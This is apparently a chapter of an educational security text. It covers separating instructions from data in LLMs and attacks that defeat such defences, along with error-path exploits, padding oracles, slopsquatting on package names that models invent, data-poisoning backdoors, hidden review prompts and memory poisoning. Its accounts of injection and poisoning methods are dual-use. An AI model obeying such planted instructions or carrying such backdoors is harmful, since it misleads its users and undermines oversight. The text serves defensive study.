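David C's argument applies to models as developers normally build them, and several research groups have tried to add the missing distinction between instructions and data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced a way to measure how well models make it. The test places an unrelated instruction, such as a simple question, either among the instructions or inside the data. A model that separates the two well answers the question in the first case and ignores it in the second. None of the nine models it tested did this reliably. Neither rewriting the prompts nor fine-tuning the models fixed the problem without making the models less useful.

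The software around a model can usually identify where each piece of text came from. An email program, for example, can distinguish the words its user typed from those that arrived in a message. Later methods pass this information to the model through a separate channel instead of as text, so an attacker who controls the message can't forge it. The methods differ in where they mark the text's source.

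*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes instructions from data at the very beginning of a language model's processing, when the model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. It rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs and changing each pair (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁). The word "send" therefore has one embedding in an instruction and a different one in data. Ordinary fine-tuning then teaches the model to work with both.

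In *Semantic Overlays*, Penman (2026) left the original model unchanged and added small networks that adjust its internal state at the marked tokens, in every layer except the first. He trained these networks on passages with planted instructions, using as the target the answer the original model gave when the planted instruction was absent. The target was therefore close to a direct specification of the intended behaviour.

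Shilov and colleagues' method modifies attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to a model's computation at the current one. A model has thousands of attention heads, and the method gives each a set of gates with values σ between 0 and 1. It multiplies the head's weight for untrusted tokens by σ, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If a head would split its attention equally between a user's request and an injected command, a gate of 0.01 on the command leaves the command with about 1% of the attention. Training can lower the gates in heads that help the model follow instructions, while other heads continue to process untrusted text. For Llama-3.3-70B, the method trains 46,080 numbers, compared with 349 million for SecAlign.

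These methods work well against fixed attacks. ASIDE, whose fine-tuning data contained no attacks, raised separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points on six models. It also reduced the average success rate of one set of attacks hidden in text from 14.7% to 4.9%, although the rate for another set fell only from 45% to 36%. Penman's overlay raised the separation score of a nine-billion-parameter model from 24.3% to 98.8%. That test resembles his training data, but the overlay also cut the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, which does not resemble it, from 12.8% to zero.

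Adaptive attacks give less favourable results. Shilov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train attacking models against Llama and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The fixed attacks in their benchmark never worked on GPT-OSS-20B, even without a defence, but the best attacking model succeeded 97% of the time. The table also shows how each defence affected the models' scores on a difficult multiple-choice exam, with five worked examples in the prompt.

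| | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack on GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Best attack on Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| Exam score, GPT-OSS-20B | 68% | 59% | 67% |
| Exam score, Llama-3.3-70B | 56% | 16% | 55% |

This is a large improvement over SecAlign, with almost no loss in exam performance. But the 10% is not an upper limit. An attacking model learns from its successes, and the one trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B had so few that it probably learned little. The attacking model trained against SecAlign did better against the gates than the one trained to beat them. An attack with access to the model's internal numbers needed about three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate against the gates as it did against the undefended model. That increase is small by the standards of cryptography, where adding two bits to a key makes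 a brute-force search four times as long.

Penman found much the same. An attacking model that rewrote its injections succeeded in 10.8% of cases against the overlay, compared with 97% against the original model. An attacker with access to the weights succeeded in 72% of 50 cases, which fell to 14% after further training on such attacks. In tests by Shilov and colleagues, agents using ASIDE completed only 10% of the AgentDojo tasks because they often failed to produce usable tool calls.

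Penman compares his overlay to the no-execute bit, which stops a processor from running data as code. The comparison is right about the mark itself, since no text in the prompt can add or remove it. But the processor's circuits enforce the no-execute bit, whereas the model has learned its response to the overlay, and the attacker's text still influences the internal states from which the model computes that response. The same is true of rotated embeddings and partly closed gates. A developer could close every gate completely, but then the model couldn't read the document it was supposed to summarise.

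### Whether separation can be complete

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a separation that holds only with some probability lets an attacker use an optimiser to find the exceptions. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and argue that a standard model can never guarantee protection. In their view, decisions such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool may depend on what untrusted text means, but should not depend on its encoding. For example, a request should lead to the same decision whether it is written in plain English or in a scrambled alphabet.

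Their argument has three steps. Standard models give a word the same embedding whoever wrote it. If the internal representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap, then even the best possible classifier will sometimes mistake one for the other. With equal amounts of each, its error rate is

½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the classifier is wrong 1% of the time. The next step is that attention mixes information from untrusted tokens into the computation that produces the model's decisions. Finally, training covers a finite number of examples and can't confirm that the model treats infinitely many encodings alike.

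The result is weaker than it sounds. The overlap is obvious for single embeddings, but Pant and colleagues assume it for the later representations, which take context into account. Zverev and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify data tokens in ASIDE models with 100% accuracy from the first layer, at least on their test set, but many attacks on those models still succeeded. Recognising the source of a text is apparently not enough to make a model act on that information. The property is also an odd proxy for security, because a model that obeyed every injected command in every encoding would satisfy it, though Pant and colleagues present it as a minimum requirement.

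They also exclude any architecture that enforces separation by construction, for example by processing trusted and untrusted text in separate networks with a restricted connection, or by leaving decisions about tools to a program outside the model. The remaining claim is close to David C's position that training alone can't provide the guarantee a parameterised query does. A developer can't infer from this how much effort an attack will take, and the experiments with gates and overlays suggest that design can change that considerably.

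### Attacks that contain no instruction

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave some attacks possible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can corrupt an agent's actions by changing the values it passes to its tools, even if the agent follows no outside instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and a thief has replaced the supplier's account number with their own. The agent obeys only its user and treats the invoice only as data, but it still pays the thief. A parameterised query has the same limitation, since it will store a false account number.

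A strict separation can also prevent legitimate work. For example, a user may ask an agent to install a program by following its manual, which requires the agent to act on instructions in a document. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss one option, a hierarchy of trust that ranks the developer's instructions first, the user's second and those from tools last. But the agent or another program would then have to identify the instructions inside the data correctly, which is much the same problem. The researchers add that the field still has no precise definition of the separation it is trying to achieve.

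Dullien's server shows that conventional software has this problem too. His toy computer keeps code and data in separate memories, so no input could become part of the program. During the linked-list attack, the code ran exactly as he had written it. The attacker only had to make the server misread one number as an address.

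## How attackers exploit error paths

Dullien's server never detected that anything had gone wrong, but many programs do detect problems such as a failed check, a timeout or a wrong answer. What a program does next is its error path. Programmers often write it last, and they seldom test it because they first have to make something break. In normal use an error path may run only a few times a year, so developers learn little about how it behaves, but an attacker who can cause the error can run it as often as they like.

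### How much damage bad error handling does

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 failures in five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They drew the sample at random from severe failures that users had reported since 2010. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost their data or their normal access to the system. In 44 of those 48 (92%), the software signalled a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. The same was true of 25% of the other failures.

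In all but one case, the developers' code checked for the error but then handled it carelessly. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the error handler was empty or only wrote a line in a log. In another 8%, a handler meant for one serious error also caught minor ones and shut down the whole system. One handler that contained little more than the comment "TODO" took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In a further 23%, any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed the mistake. The team wrote a program to search for the simplest of these patterns, and it found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems.

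The 92% is a share of disasters, so it does not mean that most error handlers are faulty. Yuan and colleagues point out that errors a program handles correctly never become failure reports.

All these failures were accidents. A commenter on Felten's post about harmless failures argued that good engineers need no special security mindset, because over a few billion events, chance produces more devious problems in systems like these than any human adversary would. The study partly supports this, since 77% of the failures needed more than one event, usually in a particular order. But 90% needed no more than three, and 74% were certain to happen once the right sequence occurred. A tester can use such a sequence to reproduce a failure, and so can an attacker who is able to cause the events, though some, such as restarting a server, are normally out of an outsider's reach.

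One of the catastrophic failures occurred in HDFS, which keeps several copies of each block of data on different machines. A client, meaning a computer that reads the data, had faulty memory and reported almost every block it read as corrupted. The central server accepted the reports without checking the copies. Once the client had reported every copy of a block, the server marked the block as unrecoverable, and nobody else could read it. An attacker could presumably have caused the same failure simply by sending false reports. An error report from a client crosses a trust boundary like any other input, but the developers had not treated it that way.

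### Error messages that reveal secrets

Some error messages help an attacker read data that should be secret. Serge Vaudenay's 2002 paper *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* described the classic case, which cryptographers call a padding oracle. An *oracle* is anything an attacker can query to learn about a secret.

Many ciphers encrypt a message in blocks of fixed length, often 16 bytes. If the message doesn't fill its last block, the sender adds padding: one byte with the value 1, two bytes each with the value 2, and so on. The receiver decrypts the message and checks that the padding is valid. Many protocols sent back an error message if it was not.

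In the mode of encryption that Vaudenay studied, the receiver decrypts each block and then combines the result with the previous encrypted block. The combining operation is XOR, written ⊕, which cancels out if someone applies it twice with the same value. Let *d* be the last byte of the decrypted block before this step, *c* the last byte of the previous encrypted block, and *p* the last byte of the secret text. Then

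p = d ⊕ c

An attacker who has intercepted the message knows *c* but not *d*. They send the two blocks to the receiver again and again, each time replacing *c* with a different value *c′*. The receiver reports an error almost every time, until the last byte comes out as 1, which is valid padding. At that point d ⊕ c′ = 1, so

p = c′ ⊕ 1 ⊕ c

The attacker knows all three values on the right, so they now know one byte of the secret. (Occasionally the block ends in a longer valid padding, such as 2 and 2, which the attacker can rule out with another attempt.) They then choose *c′* to make the last byte 2, and search for the value that makes the byte before it 2 as well.

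A byte has 256 possible values, so guessing one takes 128 attempts on average, and guessing a 16-byte block one byte at a time takes about 2,000. Guessing the whole block at once would involve 2¹²⁸ possibilities, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A combination lock that clicks at each correct digit is easier to open for the same reason. The attacker never learns the key, and the cipher itself may be sound.

Sending the same message for every kind of error doesn't fully fix the problem, because response times can still reveal which error occurred. As another reader of Felten's post pointed out, if a computer rejects a request for a nonexistent file faster than a request for a forbidden one, anybody can find out which confidential files exist. Developers of encryption software found such leaks hard to remove. According to the Wikipedia article *Padding oracle attack*, the fix for a timing-based version called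 Lucky Thirteen introduced another padding oracle into OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The new flaw became known in 2016.

The detector scores that Nasr and colleagues used to improve their prompt injections gave them the same kind of help.

### Checks that fail open

When a security check breaks, the system still has to do something with the request. It fails open if it allows the action and fails closed if it refuses. Programmers seldom choose to fail open, but they can easily do it by accident, as in this fragment:

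```
allowed = True
try:
    allowed = ask_permission_server(user, file)
except Timeout:
    write_to_log("permission server did not answer")

if allowed:
    open_file(file)
```

The code is correct as long as the permission server answers. If the server doesn't answer in time, the program writes a log entry, `allowed` keeps its starting value, and anyone can open any file. An attacker could flood the permission server with requests until it stops answering, then open the payroll file. Error handlers of this kind caused a quarter of the catastrophic failures in Yuan and colleagues' sample. The programmer only has to change `True` to `False` in the first line to make the program fail closed.

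The drawback of failing closed is that the same flood of requests locks everyone out. Which failure is worse depends on what the check protects. A bank should refuse a transfer it can't verify. An electronic lock on a fire exit should open when the power fails, even though a burglar could cut the power.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes a list of the ten most serious risks to web applications, added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to the 2025 edition. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists the 24 types of weakness in the new category, including failing open, putting sensitive information in an error message, and detecting an error without acting on it. Cyber Security News reports that these weaknesses were previously scattered under "poor code quality", which a team might treat as untidiness to clean up when it has time. Grouping them by what happens in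 abnormal conditions makes it easier to see that an attacker may be able to create those conditions.

### Harmless failures and donotreply.com

Felten thought security people were right to be irritated by the many errors that seem to need no handling, because an attacker can often combine several into something dangerous. He uses the term "harmless failure" for cases in which an adversary can cause an odd result that does no direct damage, such as the misdirected ants.

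His example was the email address donotreply@donotreply.com. Companies put it in the "From" line of automatic messages, such as flight delay notices, when they didn't want an answer. They didn't own the domain, but a reply that went nowhere seemed to do no harm. Then someone registered the domain and began to receive everything addressed to it, including customers' replies and the notices that mail servers send when a message can't be delivered. Some of these notices had a copy of the original message attached. The new owner received bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

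Felten saw two ways to avoid this. A company could have worked out that some of the mail reaching the address would be sensitive. Or it could have decided that no good would come of sending mail to a stranger's domain, and used another address without working out what might go wrong. He preferred the second because it doesn't depend on being cleverer than the attacker. One of his readers mentioned RFC 2606, an internet standard that reserves certain domain names so that nobody can register them. If the sender address had ended in ".invalid", for instance, the undelivered mail would not have reached anyone.

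No team can remove every harmless oddity from its systems, but a name that nobody owns and anyone can register deserves suspicion. Language models produce many such names.

### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers build most software partly from packages other people have written. Programmers download these packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone can publish. Installing a package can run its author's code on the programmer's computer, so a malicious package can do a lot of damage.

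Language models that write code sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation command fails, and the programmer spends a minute looking for the right name. But if an attacker who knows the invented name has registered it and uploaded malicious code, the same command succeeds and installs that code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation introduced the term "slopsquatting" for this practice in April 2025, according to the Czech site Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*.

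*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) is the largest early measurement. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half the requests came from popular questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Code alone doesn't always show which packages it needs, so the researchers also asked each model to list them. They compared every name with the registries' full lists from January 2024.

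The models recommended packages 2.23 million times. In 440,445 cases (19.7%), the package did not exist, and these cases included 205,474 different names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, averaged 5.2%, compared with 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The team counted an invented name as real if somebody had registered it by January 2024, so the true rates may be higher.

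### Why repeated errors are worth attacking

As with the odd wording that wins refunds, the error rate alone doesn't show how much an attacker can gain. If a model gives every programmer the same invented name, an attacker can ask the question once, register the name and reach everyone else who asks. The attacker would have almost no chance of registering the right names in advance if the model made up a different random one for each programmer.

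To test how consistently models repeat invented package names, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced one and repeated each request ten times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Overall, 58% of the names recurred more than once. An attacker can exploit this without seeing anyone else's conversations. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how attackers could watch the output of popular models at scale, collect the names the models invent most often, and register those first.

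The experiment repeated identical requests to the same model, which favours the attacker because real programmers word their questions differently. Models also invent different names, and 81% of the names in the study were each invented by only one model. An attacker would therefore do best to pick one popular model and study common questions.

Registries already have some protection against an older trick, in which the attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package. According to Root.cz, npm refuses names that are too close to existing ones. This rule would catch few of the invented names. In the Python tests, only 13% of them differed from a real name by one or two characters, while nearly half differed by six or more.

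People do install packages that models have invented, once someone registers them. Root.cz describes an experiment by Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security, who noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent package called huggingface-cli and registered an empty one under that name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of these were probably automatic, since mirrors and scanners copy new packages too, but Alibaba had also copied the faulty installation command into the documentation of one of its projects.

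Invented names can also spread when people copy them. A researcher at the security company Aikido found references to a nonexistent package called react-codeshift, apparently a blend of the real packages jscodeshift and react-codemod. According to Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026), the name first appeared in AI-written instruction files for agents, and programmers spread it to 237 GitHub projects by copying those files. The researcher registered the name to keep attackers from taking it, and downloads followed.

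Neither package contained malicious code, so these cases show only that an attack would have had victims. Root.cz counts PhantomRaven, a campaign that Koi Security described in October 2025, among the first large public cases in which researchers identified slopsquatting in actual malware.

### Why checking the registry does not help

Spracklen and colleagues reject the commonly advised defence of checking that a package exists before installing it, because the check passes as soon as the attacker registers the name. The check may work as designed, but it relies on a fact that the attacker can change.

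In *Slopsquatting*, the programmer Tim Schipper (2026) tried the advice on four names that a recent paper had given as examples of packages invented by models. All four existed on PyPI. One was "tabula", which a model might recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats plain-text tables and was last released in 2012, and the programmer needs "tabula-py" instead. Schipper's account gives no sign that tabula is malicious. But programmers can't rely on a check to decide what to install if it passes both an old package with the wrong purpose and a new one from an attacker.

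Other defences try to stop the model from inventing names. Spracklen and colleagues tested three such defences on two open models: adding the names of relevant real packages to the prompt, asking the model to check its own answer and try again up to five times, and fine-tuning the model on earlier answers without the invented names.

| Defence | Invented packages, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Invented packages, CodeLlama 7B |
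|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Real packages added to the prompt | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Model checks its own answer | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning reduced invented package names the most, but it cut the share of programming problems that DeepSeek Coder solved on a standard test from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama gained almost nothing from checking its own answers because it accepted most names as valid. A lower rate of invention also helps less against attackers than against accidents, because if the remaining names recur, an attacker needs only one that many people will see. The team thought a list of known good packages would be more effective than a registry check, though it called the list a blunt method that needs constant updating.

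Newer models still recommend packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five of them with about 40,000 requests each. The share of recommended packages that did not exist ranged from 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini), so the best of the five was about level with GPT-4 Turbo two years earlier. Some of the five were their developers' smaller models, and the most capable models may do better.

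*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found a much higher average for Python, 24.7%. Some of the models were very small, which probably explains much of the difference. Giving the models information about real packages reduced the rate to 11.5%. These figures also depend heavily on the counting method. Some names, such as "json", belong to modules that come with Python and need no installation. Counting them as inventions would have raised the average to 32.3%.

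### Agents that handle their own errors

A coding agent may read a package recommendation, run the install command and deal with the result on its own, so there may be no programmer to see an installation error and wonder whether the package is real.

The name doesn't have to come from a model. Some websites publish documentation for AI agents in files called llms.txt. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that researchers found such files on major companies' sites pointing to package names nobody had registered. The researchers registered one, and in less than an hour a Fortune 500 company's coding agent had contacted a server they controlled. The agent followed its documentation correctly. As with donotreply.com, the mistake was using a name without registering it.

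No one seems to have published measurements of how often attackers succeed against the rest of an agent's error handling. Rabanser and colleagues injected tool faults at random and found that most agents coped well, but an attacker would choose both the fault and its timing. The case for concern therefore rests on how agents work and what has happened with older software.

When a tool fails, the software around the model usually adds the error message to the prompt so that the model can decide what to do next. If the tool was fetching a web page, whoever runs the website can write that message. They might write that the session has expired and that the agent must log in again at a different address. This is a prompt injection, and it may be harder to recognise than most because changing the plan is a reasonable response to an error. The software makes the same mistake as the HDFS server if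 it trusts an error report regardless of who sent it.

Agents also tend to retry after a failure, which can give an attacker extra chances to get a malicious message past a filter. A retry can also do harm by repeating an action that already succeeded. For example, an agent may pay twice if the confirmation of its first payment gets lost.

The repeated package names suggest that asking a model the same question twice won't always expose its mistakes. A model that gives the same wrong name ten times out of ten will pass any test that only compares its answers.

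When retries fail, many systems fall back on a simpler method, which may be less secure. In the POODLE attack of 2014 on web encryption, the attacker interfered with a connection until the browser and server fell back to SSL 3.0, an obsolete protocol, and then used a padding oracle to read the data. An agent might have a similar weakness if a large model reviews its actions and a small one takes over whenever the large one is too slow. An attacker could try to avoid the stricter review by sending a very long document to cause a timeout.

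An operator can make the agent fail closed, so that it stops whenever the reviewing model doesn't answer or a safety filter raises an alarm, but an attacker can then stop it on purpose. Suppose a company uses an agent to sort complaints about its suppliers. A supplier that expects a complaint could hide a sentence about making explosives in the documents it sends customers. When a customer attaches one of those documents to a complaint, the filter blocks the whole complaint, and no one at the company reads it.

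Refusals cause problems even when nobody provokes them. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5% of the programming requests. This helped give it the lowest share of answers containing an invented package, 2.15%, but among the packages it did recommend, the share that were invented was the highest. An operator who tires of blocked complaints might let the agent process them without the filter, and the supplier could then put an instruction in the same hidden sentence.

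## Who writes a system's inputs and what they stand to gain

The supplier hides its sentence because it has learned that its customers no longer read every complaint themselves. A builder usually treats inputs as samples from a distribution, and so expects next year's complaints to resemble last year's. But someone taking the attacker's view treats inputs as messages from people who want something and may write differently once they know how the system uses their words.

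These people need not be criminals. In two of the best-documented cases, they were researchers who wanted good reviews and companies that wanted recommendations.

### Who can write to an AI system

An AI system takes in text through several channels, and its users see only some of them. Developers collect training data before release and may add feedback later, mostly ratings of the model's answers. When running, the system reads web pages, tool results and the user's prompts. Many assistants also have a memory that carries facts and preferences from one conversation into later ones. The costs and gains below are rough estimates.

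| Channel | Who can write to it | What it costs them | What they might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who publishes on the web or edits Wikipedia; contractors who write examples | A few hundred documents | Hidden behaviour in every product that uses the model |
| Retrieved pages | Site owners; people who post comments, job adverts or product listings | One line of hidden text | Publicity, fewer visits from AI crawlers, or control of an agent |
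| Tool results | Whoever runs the tool; anyone whose text it passes on, such as the sender of an email | One message | Money, private data or an action in the user's account |
| User prompts | The user; anyone who gets the user to click a link or paste some text | A few minutes | A forbidden answer or an undeserved refund |
| Feedback | Users who rate answers; contractors who rate them for pay | A free account or a temporary job | A model that favours their opinions or products |
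| Stored memory | The user; the author of any page, file or link the assistant opens | One click by the user | A favourable mention in many later conversations |

The user is the obvious author of the input in only two of the six channels, and other people can write to those too. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attacker may be able to influence a model through its data or tools without any input from the user.

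### How an accurate rule loses its accuracy

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem a mathematical form. It starts from the finding that children whose parents own many books tend to do better at school. A school could predict which applicants will do well by counting the books in their homes. But books are cheap, and parents who heard about the rule could buy many that nobody reads.

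The model is a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule *f*, which gives each applicant a value of 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant knows the rule and can change an applicant's features from *x* to *y* at a cost of c(x, y). Contestant's payoff is

f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from rejection (−1) to acceptance (1) is worth 2, so a rejected applicant changes something only if the lowest-cost way to be accepted costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the share of applicants it classifies correctly, based on what they were like before any changes.

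Suppose the school accepts every child with at least 100 books at home. A second-hand book costs £2, and each family values a place at £100, so a family will buy books if it needs fewer than 50 more. The table shows six families under this rule and under a stricter one that requires 150 books.

| Family | Books at home | Child would do well | Cost of reaching 100 | Result | Cost of reaching 150 | Result |
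|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | No | £160 | Rejected | £260 | Rejected |
| B | 40 | No | £120 | Rejected | £220 | Rejected |
| C | 60 | No | £80 | Buys, accepted | £180 | Rejected |
| D | 80 | No | £40 | Buys, accepted | £140 | Rejected |
| E | 110 | Yes | £0 | Accepted | £80 | Buys, accepted |
| F | 130 | Yes | £0 | Accepted | £40 | Buys, accepted |

The 100-book rule is right about all six children before anyone knows about it. After families C and D learn of the rule and buy books, it is right about only four. The children are the same as before, and no test on earlier applicants would have revealed a problem.

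The school can restore its accuracy by raising the threshold to 150, because families C and D would then have to spend more than a place is worth to them. But families E and F, whose children deserve places, would have to buy books too. If family F is too honest to do so, or never hears about the rule, the school would reject a child it should have accepted.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for choosing a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change is the difference between the price of the new state and the price of the old one, as with books. For costs in general, they proved that finding even a good approximation is NP-hard, so probably no fast method exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that local optima, meaning rules that no small change can improve, are also hard to find. No algorithm can always find one in polynomial time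 unless two classes of problem, called P and PLS, are the same.

The team also tried its method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It scored each of 15 features by how difficult or damaging it would be for a spammer to change. A spammer can easily add words, but a spam message without its link or telephone number has lost its purpose. The method gives more weight to features with higher scores. It outperformed a standard classifier even when simulated spammers changed their messages only slightly and the scores were partly wrong. The simulated spammers always made the best possible response, which real ones may not.

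A school could also keep its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues do not think this is reliable, since rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Regulators also sometimes require organisations to disclose their rules.

### When an attack pays

The families' decision can be put in a more general form. If *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds, *G* the gain from success and *C* the cost of trying, the attack pays when

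pG > C

For the families, the probability of success, *p*, was 1. A hidden line on a web page might work only one time in a thousand, but if each attempt costs a penny and a success is worth £50, the average return is five pence per attempt. The attack is still profitable, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily deter attackers.

The condition leaves out punishment. If an attacker has a chance *q* of being caught and losing an amount *F*, the right-hand side becomes C + qF. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the lever as audit risk. An audit could discourage family C from buying books without making family F buy any.

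It also treats each attack separately, although a search that is too expensive for one victim may be profitable if the attacker reuses the result against a thousand. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models will change this calculation by making the search cheap. Human attackers have tended to look for one obscure bug in a product with millions of users, whereas a model could find thousands of easy bugs in products with only thousands of users each and tailor an attack to each victim. Some of these attacks were still too expensive to use widely in 2025, but the team expected them to become more attractive as models got cheaper. A small organisation that has relied on not being worth attacking may therefore need to revise its threat model.

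Attackers act on their own estimates of *p* and *G*, which can be wrong, and some want attention or revenge instead of money. The condition also omits the victim's loss, which may be far greater than the attacker's gain. A thief who deletes a company's records to hide a £50 theft gains only £50, but the company loses its records as well as the money. A defender can use the condition to guess which attacks are likely, but not to decide how much to spend on preventing them.

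### How few documents it takes to poison a model

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web. In a data poisoning attack, someone plants documents on the web or in another source of training data to change what a model learns. The aim is often a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. A developer's tests are unlikely to include the trigger, just as ordinary traffic is unlikely to include a forgotten maintenance password.

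*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoning a large model takes about as many documents as poisoning a small one. Earlier research assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

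The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where developers often use examples written by outside contractors. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but included some examples of the model complying after a trigger. The number of these examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

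The study suggests that *C* is much lower than researchers had thought, since almost anyone can publish 250 web pages. It is weaker evidence about *p* and *G*. The team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training, but few attackers would profit from it. The team also did not test whether a backdoor planted in web text survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. More complicated behaviour, such as making an agent leak files under certain conditions, might need more documents. The largest models in use probably have far more than 13 billion parameters, although nothing in the results suggests that size alone would protect them.

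### Hidden instructions to peer reviewers

Some researchers who review papers for academic conferences and journals paste them into a language model and submit what it writes. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that some authors had begun hiding instructions to those models in their papers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv with such instructions in white or microscopic text. Ten had only a demand for a positive review, three had an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two had both. The other three had a detailed outline for the review, which listed strengths to praise and allowed only trivial weaknesses, such as minor formatting problems in the figures.

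Lin regards 18 as a lower bound, because an author could insert the text for the confidential review and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Several of the instructions were identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. One author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the text as a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would ask for something conspicuous that didn't help the author, such as a review of a different paper.

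Suppose one reviewer in ten uses a model, the model follows the hidden line 80% of the time, and a kinder review changes the decision in one case out of eight. Multiplied together, these give the line a 1% chance of getting the paper accepted. An author who needs a publication to get a job might think that chance worth a minute's work, particularly if nobody seems to be checking.

Evidence on whether these instructions work is mixed. Lin cites an earlier study in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, the hidden text had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. *Publish to Perish* (2025) took one of the instructions found on arXiv and tried it on two papers that a conference had rejected. OpenAI's GPT-4o still listed weaknesses in both but gave them average ratings of 8.7 and 8.

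The organisers of ICML, a large machine learning conference, then used the same method against reviewers. They hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. In tests shortly before the deadline, most leading models complied more than 80% of the time.

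The organisers took action only against reviewers who had agreed not to use language models, and nobody who strongly preferred the more permissive policy had been made to work under the strict one. The organisers found 795 offending reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people, and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among the offenders. The real number of violations was probably higher, since a reviewer could avoid the trap by rewording the model's answer. Using a model saves a reviewer several hours, and until then there had been little risk of being caught. ICML increased both the chance of being caught, *q*, and the penalty, *F*.

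Such traps also affect honest people. NeurIPS, another large conference, hid similar instructions in its papers in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer saw the text when he converted a paper to another format. He assumed the authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper, but then found hidden instructions in a second one. He objected that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship reviewing depends on.

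### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these prompts ask for more than a summary. A typical one also tells the assistant to remember the website as a trusted source for future conversations. If the assistant saves this instruction in its memory, it may favour that site weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button. Microsoft's researchers imagine a finance director who asks an assistant to compare cloud providers and signs a contract worth millions with the one that planted such an instruction.

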